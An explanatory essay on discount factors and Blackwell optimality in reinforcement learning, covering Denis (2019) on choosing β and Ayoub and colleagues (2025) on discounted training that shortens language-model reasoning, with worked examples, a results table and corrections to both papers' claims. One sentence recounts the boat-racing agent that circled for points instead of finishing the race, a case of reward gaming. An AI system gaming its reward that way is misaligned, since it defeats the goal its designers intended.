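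### Learning at a fixed discount factor

In reinforcement learning, a program learns a strategy from rewards by trial and error. *Issues Concerning the Realizability of Blackwell Optimal Policies in Reinforcement Learning* (Denis, 2019) reports that programmers usually set the discount factor β to around 0.9 without giving a reason.

Denis gives an example in which the best strategy for a fixed β can fail to have the highest long-run average. A program can stay put for a small reward ε in every period, or walk H steps to a state that pays 1 in every period. Staying is worth ε/(1 − β) and walking is worth βᴴ/(1 − β), so staying is better when ε exceeds βᴴ. With ε = 0.01, walking becomes better at a β of 0.63 if the distance is 10 steps, 0.955 if it is 100, and 0.995 if it is 1,000. A program with β = 0.9 stays put whenever the distance is 44 steps or more. If a programmer knows only two of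 the distance, the small reward and the large reward, no choice of β is guaranteed to give the strategy with the highest long-run average.

Denis measures the harm by "Blackwell regret", the difference in value between a Blackwell optimal strategy and the learned one. If the program used a β below the Blackwell optimal strategy's cut-off, Denis evaluates both strategies at the cut-off and claims that this regret is always positive. But in this example they tie at the cut-off, so staying has zero regret. A higher β gives a more useful measure. For a distance of 100 steps and β = 0.99, walking is worth 36.6 and staying is worth 1.

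Setting β above the cut-off may not be enough either, because learning algorithms stop at an approximate answer. Denis tested delayed Q-learning, which is guaranteed, with high probability, to find a strategy within a chosen tolerance of the best. When β exceeded the cut-off of about 0.847 by less than 10⁻¹⁰, all five runs settled on the small reward after about 26 billion steps each. With β = 0.85, all five found the Blackwell optimal strategy after about 100 billion steps each. In both experiments the measured difference between the two strategies was far smaller than the tolerance, so either strategy would have met the guarantee. The result at 0.85 doesn't show that the algorithm would succeed in other processes.

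A learner with few observations can also do better with a low β, even when judged at a higher one. Denis describes earlier work that splits a learner's error into two parts. One comes from using too low a β and doesn't shrink with more data. The other comes from having too little data, and the bound on it grows like 1/(1 − β)². With enough data, most of the error comes from the low β.

Denis also suggests that a low β could explain a well-known failure in which a program playing a boat-racing game drove in circles collecting points instead of finishing the race. But if circling earns points forever and finishing earns a single prize, a higher β makes circling more attractive, so the problem is the reward.

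### Shorter answers from language models

Ayoub, Asadi and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning*, apply Blackwell optimality to language models that write out their reasoning before answering. Each token (a word or part of a word) is an action, and the state is the text so far. The model receives a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. With discounting, a correct answer is worth less the more tokens the model takes to reach it.

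If a model answers correctly with probability p, and its correct answers take L tokens on average, its expected discounted reward is

p − (1 − β) p(L − 1) + terms of order (1 − β)².

Ayoub and colleagues prove that, within a finite class of strategies, every Blackwell optimal strategy has the highest accuracy and, among the most accurate strategies, the shortest correct answers on average. They argue that training with a discount factor β slightly below one should therefore shorten answers without making them less accurate, up to a point that depends on the model and the problem.

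How close β must be to one depends on how much accuracy the extra tokens add. Suppose a model can give a 100-token answer that is right 90 per cent of the time or a 200-token answer that is right 91 per cent of the time. The longer answer is better only if β is above about 0.99989.

The researchers trained four openly available models on mathematics problems, with and without discounting. They trained the two smaller models on GSM8K, a set of school problems, and on MATH, a harder set. They trained the two larger ones on a separate collection and tested them on four other sets. They discounted only the reward for correctness, and counted only reasoning tokens. When they discounted the whole response, accuracy on GSM8K fell by 0.5 to 1 percentage point, partly because the model sometimes left out required formatting. They also penalised rapid changes to the model, because strong pressure to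 be brief can make a model stop reasoning altogether.

| Model | Test | Correct, undiscounted (%) | Correct, discounted (%) | Tokens, undiscounted | Tokens, discounted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | GSM8K | 91.1 | 91.1 | 218 | 170 |
| Llama 3 8B | GSM8K | 80.9 | 81.1 | 125 | 109 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | MATH | 64.8 | 64.6 | 491 | 385 |
| Llama 3 8B | MATH | 24.5 | 24.8 | 328 | 258 |
| Phi-4 | AMC 2023 | 51.0 | 61.0 | 1,134 | 716 |
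| Phi-4 | AIME 2025 | 14.0 | 19.3 | 1,264 | 800 |
| Phi-4 | MINERVA | 28.5 | 29.9 | 554 | 318 |
| Phi-4 | OLYMPIAD | 36.9 | 35.7 | 1,060 | 708 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | AMC 2023 | 50.0 | 59.5 | 737 | 582 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | AIME 2025 | 10.0 | 10.7 | 891 | 700 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | MINERVA | 27.2 | 27.4 | 522 | 437 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | OLYMPIAD | 35.1 | 34.8 | 798 | 684 |

Answers became 13 to 43 per cent shorter, and accuracy never fell by more than 1.3 points. In a further test with a smaller model, Qwen3 1.7B, lower values of β kept shortening the answers but could reduce accuracy.

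The theorem supports this argument only in part, because it guarantees that a suitable β exists but gives no practical way to find it. The paper's bound on the threshold depends on the number of states, and every possible sequence of tokens is a state. A vocabulary of 30,000 tokens gives 27 trillion sequences of three tokens. Ayoub and colleagues instead tried different values of β and, among those that matched the undiscounted accuracy in training, kept the one with the shortest answers. Because β had to match that accuracy to be chosen, the results on problems outside the training set are better evidence that discounting preserves accuracy.

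The theorem also concerns the best strategy in a class, and training may not find that strategy. Discounting can't raise the highest achievable accuracy, so the theorem doesn't explain the gains of about 10 points on AMC 2023.

It also doesn't cover wrong answers, which earn nothing however long they are. On AIME 2025, Qwen2.5 14B got only about a tenth of the problems right, yet its average answer became 192 tokens shorter. If only the correct answers had changed, each would have had to lose about 1,800 tokens, twice the average length of all its answers. The wrong answers almost certainly became shorter too, perhaps because the model can't predict which answers will be right.

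A strategy can be among the most accurate, with the shortest correct answers on average, and still not be Blackwell optimal. The paper's corollary that such strategies are exactly the Blackwell optimal ones is therefore false in general. Suppose one strategy answers two equally likely questions correctly in 3 tokens each, and another answers them correctly in 2 and 4 tokens. Both are always right and average 3 tokens, but their discounted rewards are β² and (β + β³)/2. The second reward is larger by β(1 − β)²/2 at every β between 0 and 1, so if these are the only two strategies in the class, only the second is Blackwell optimal.
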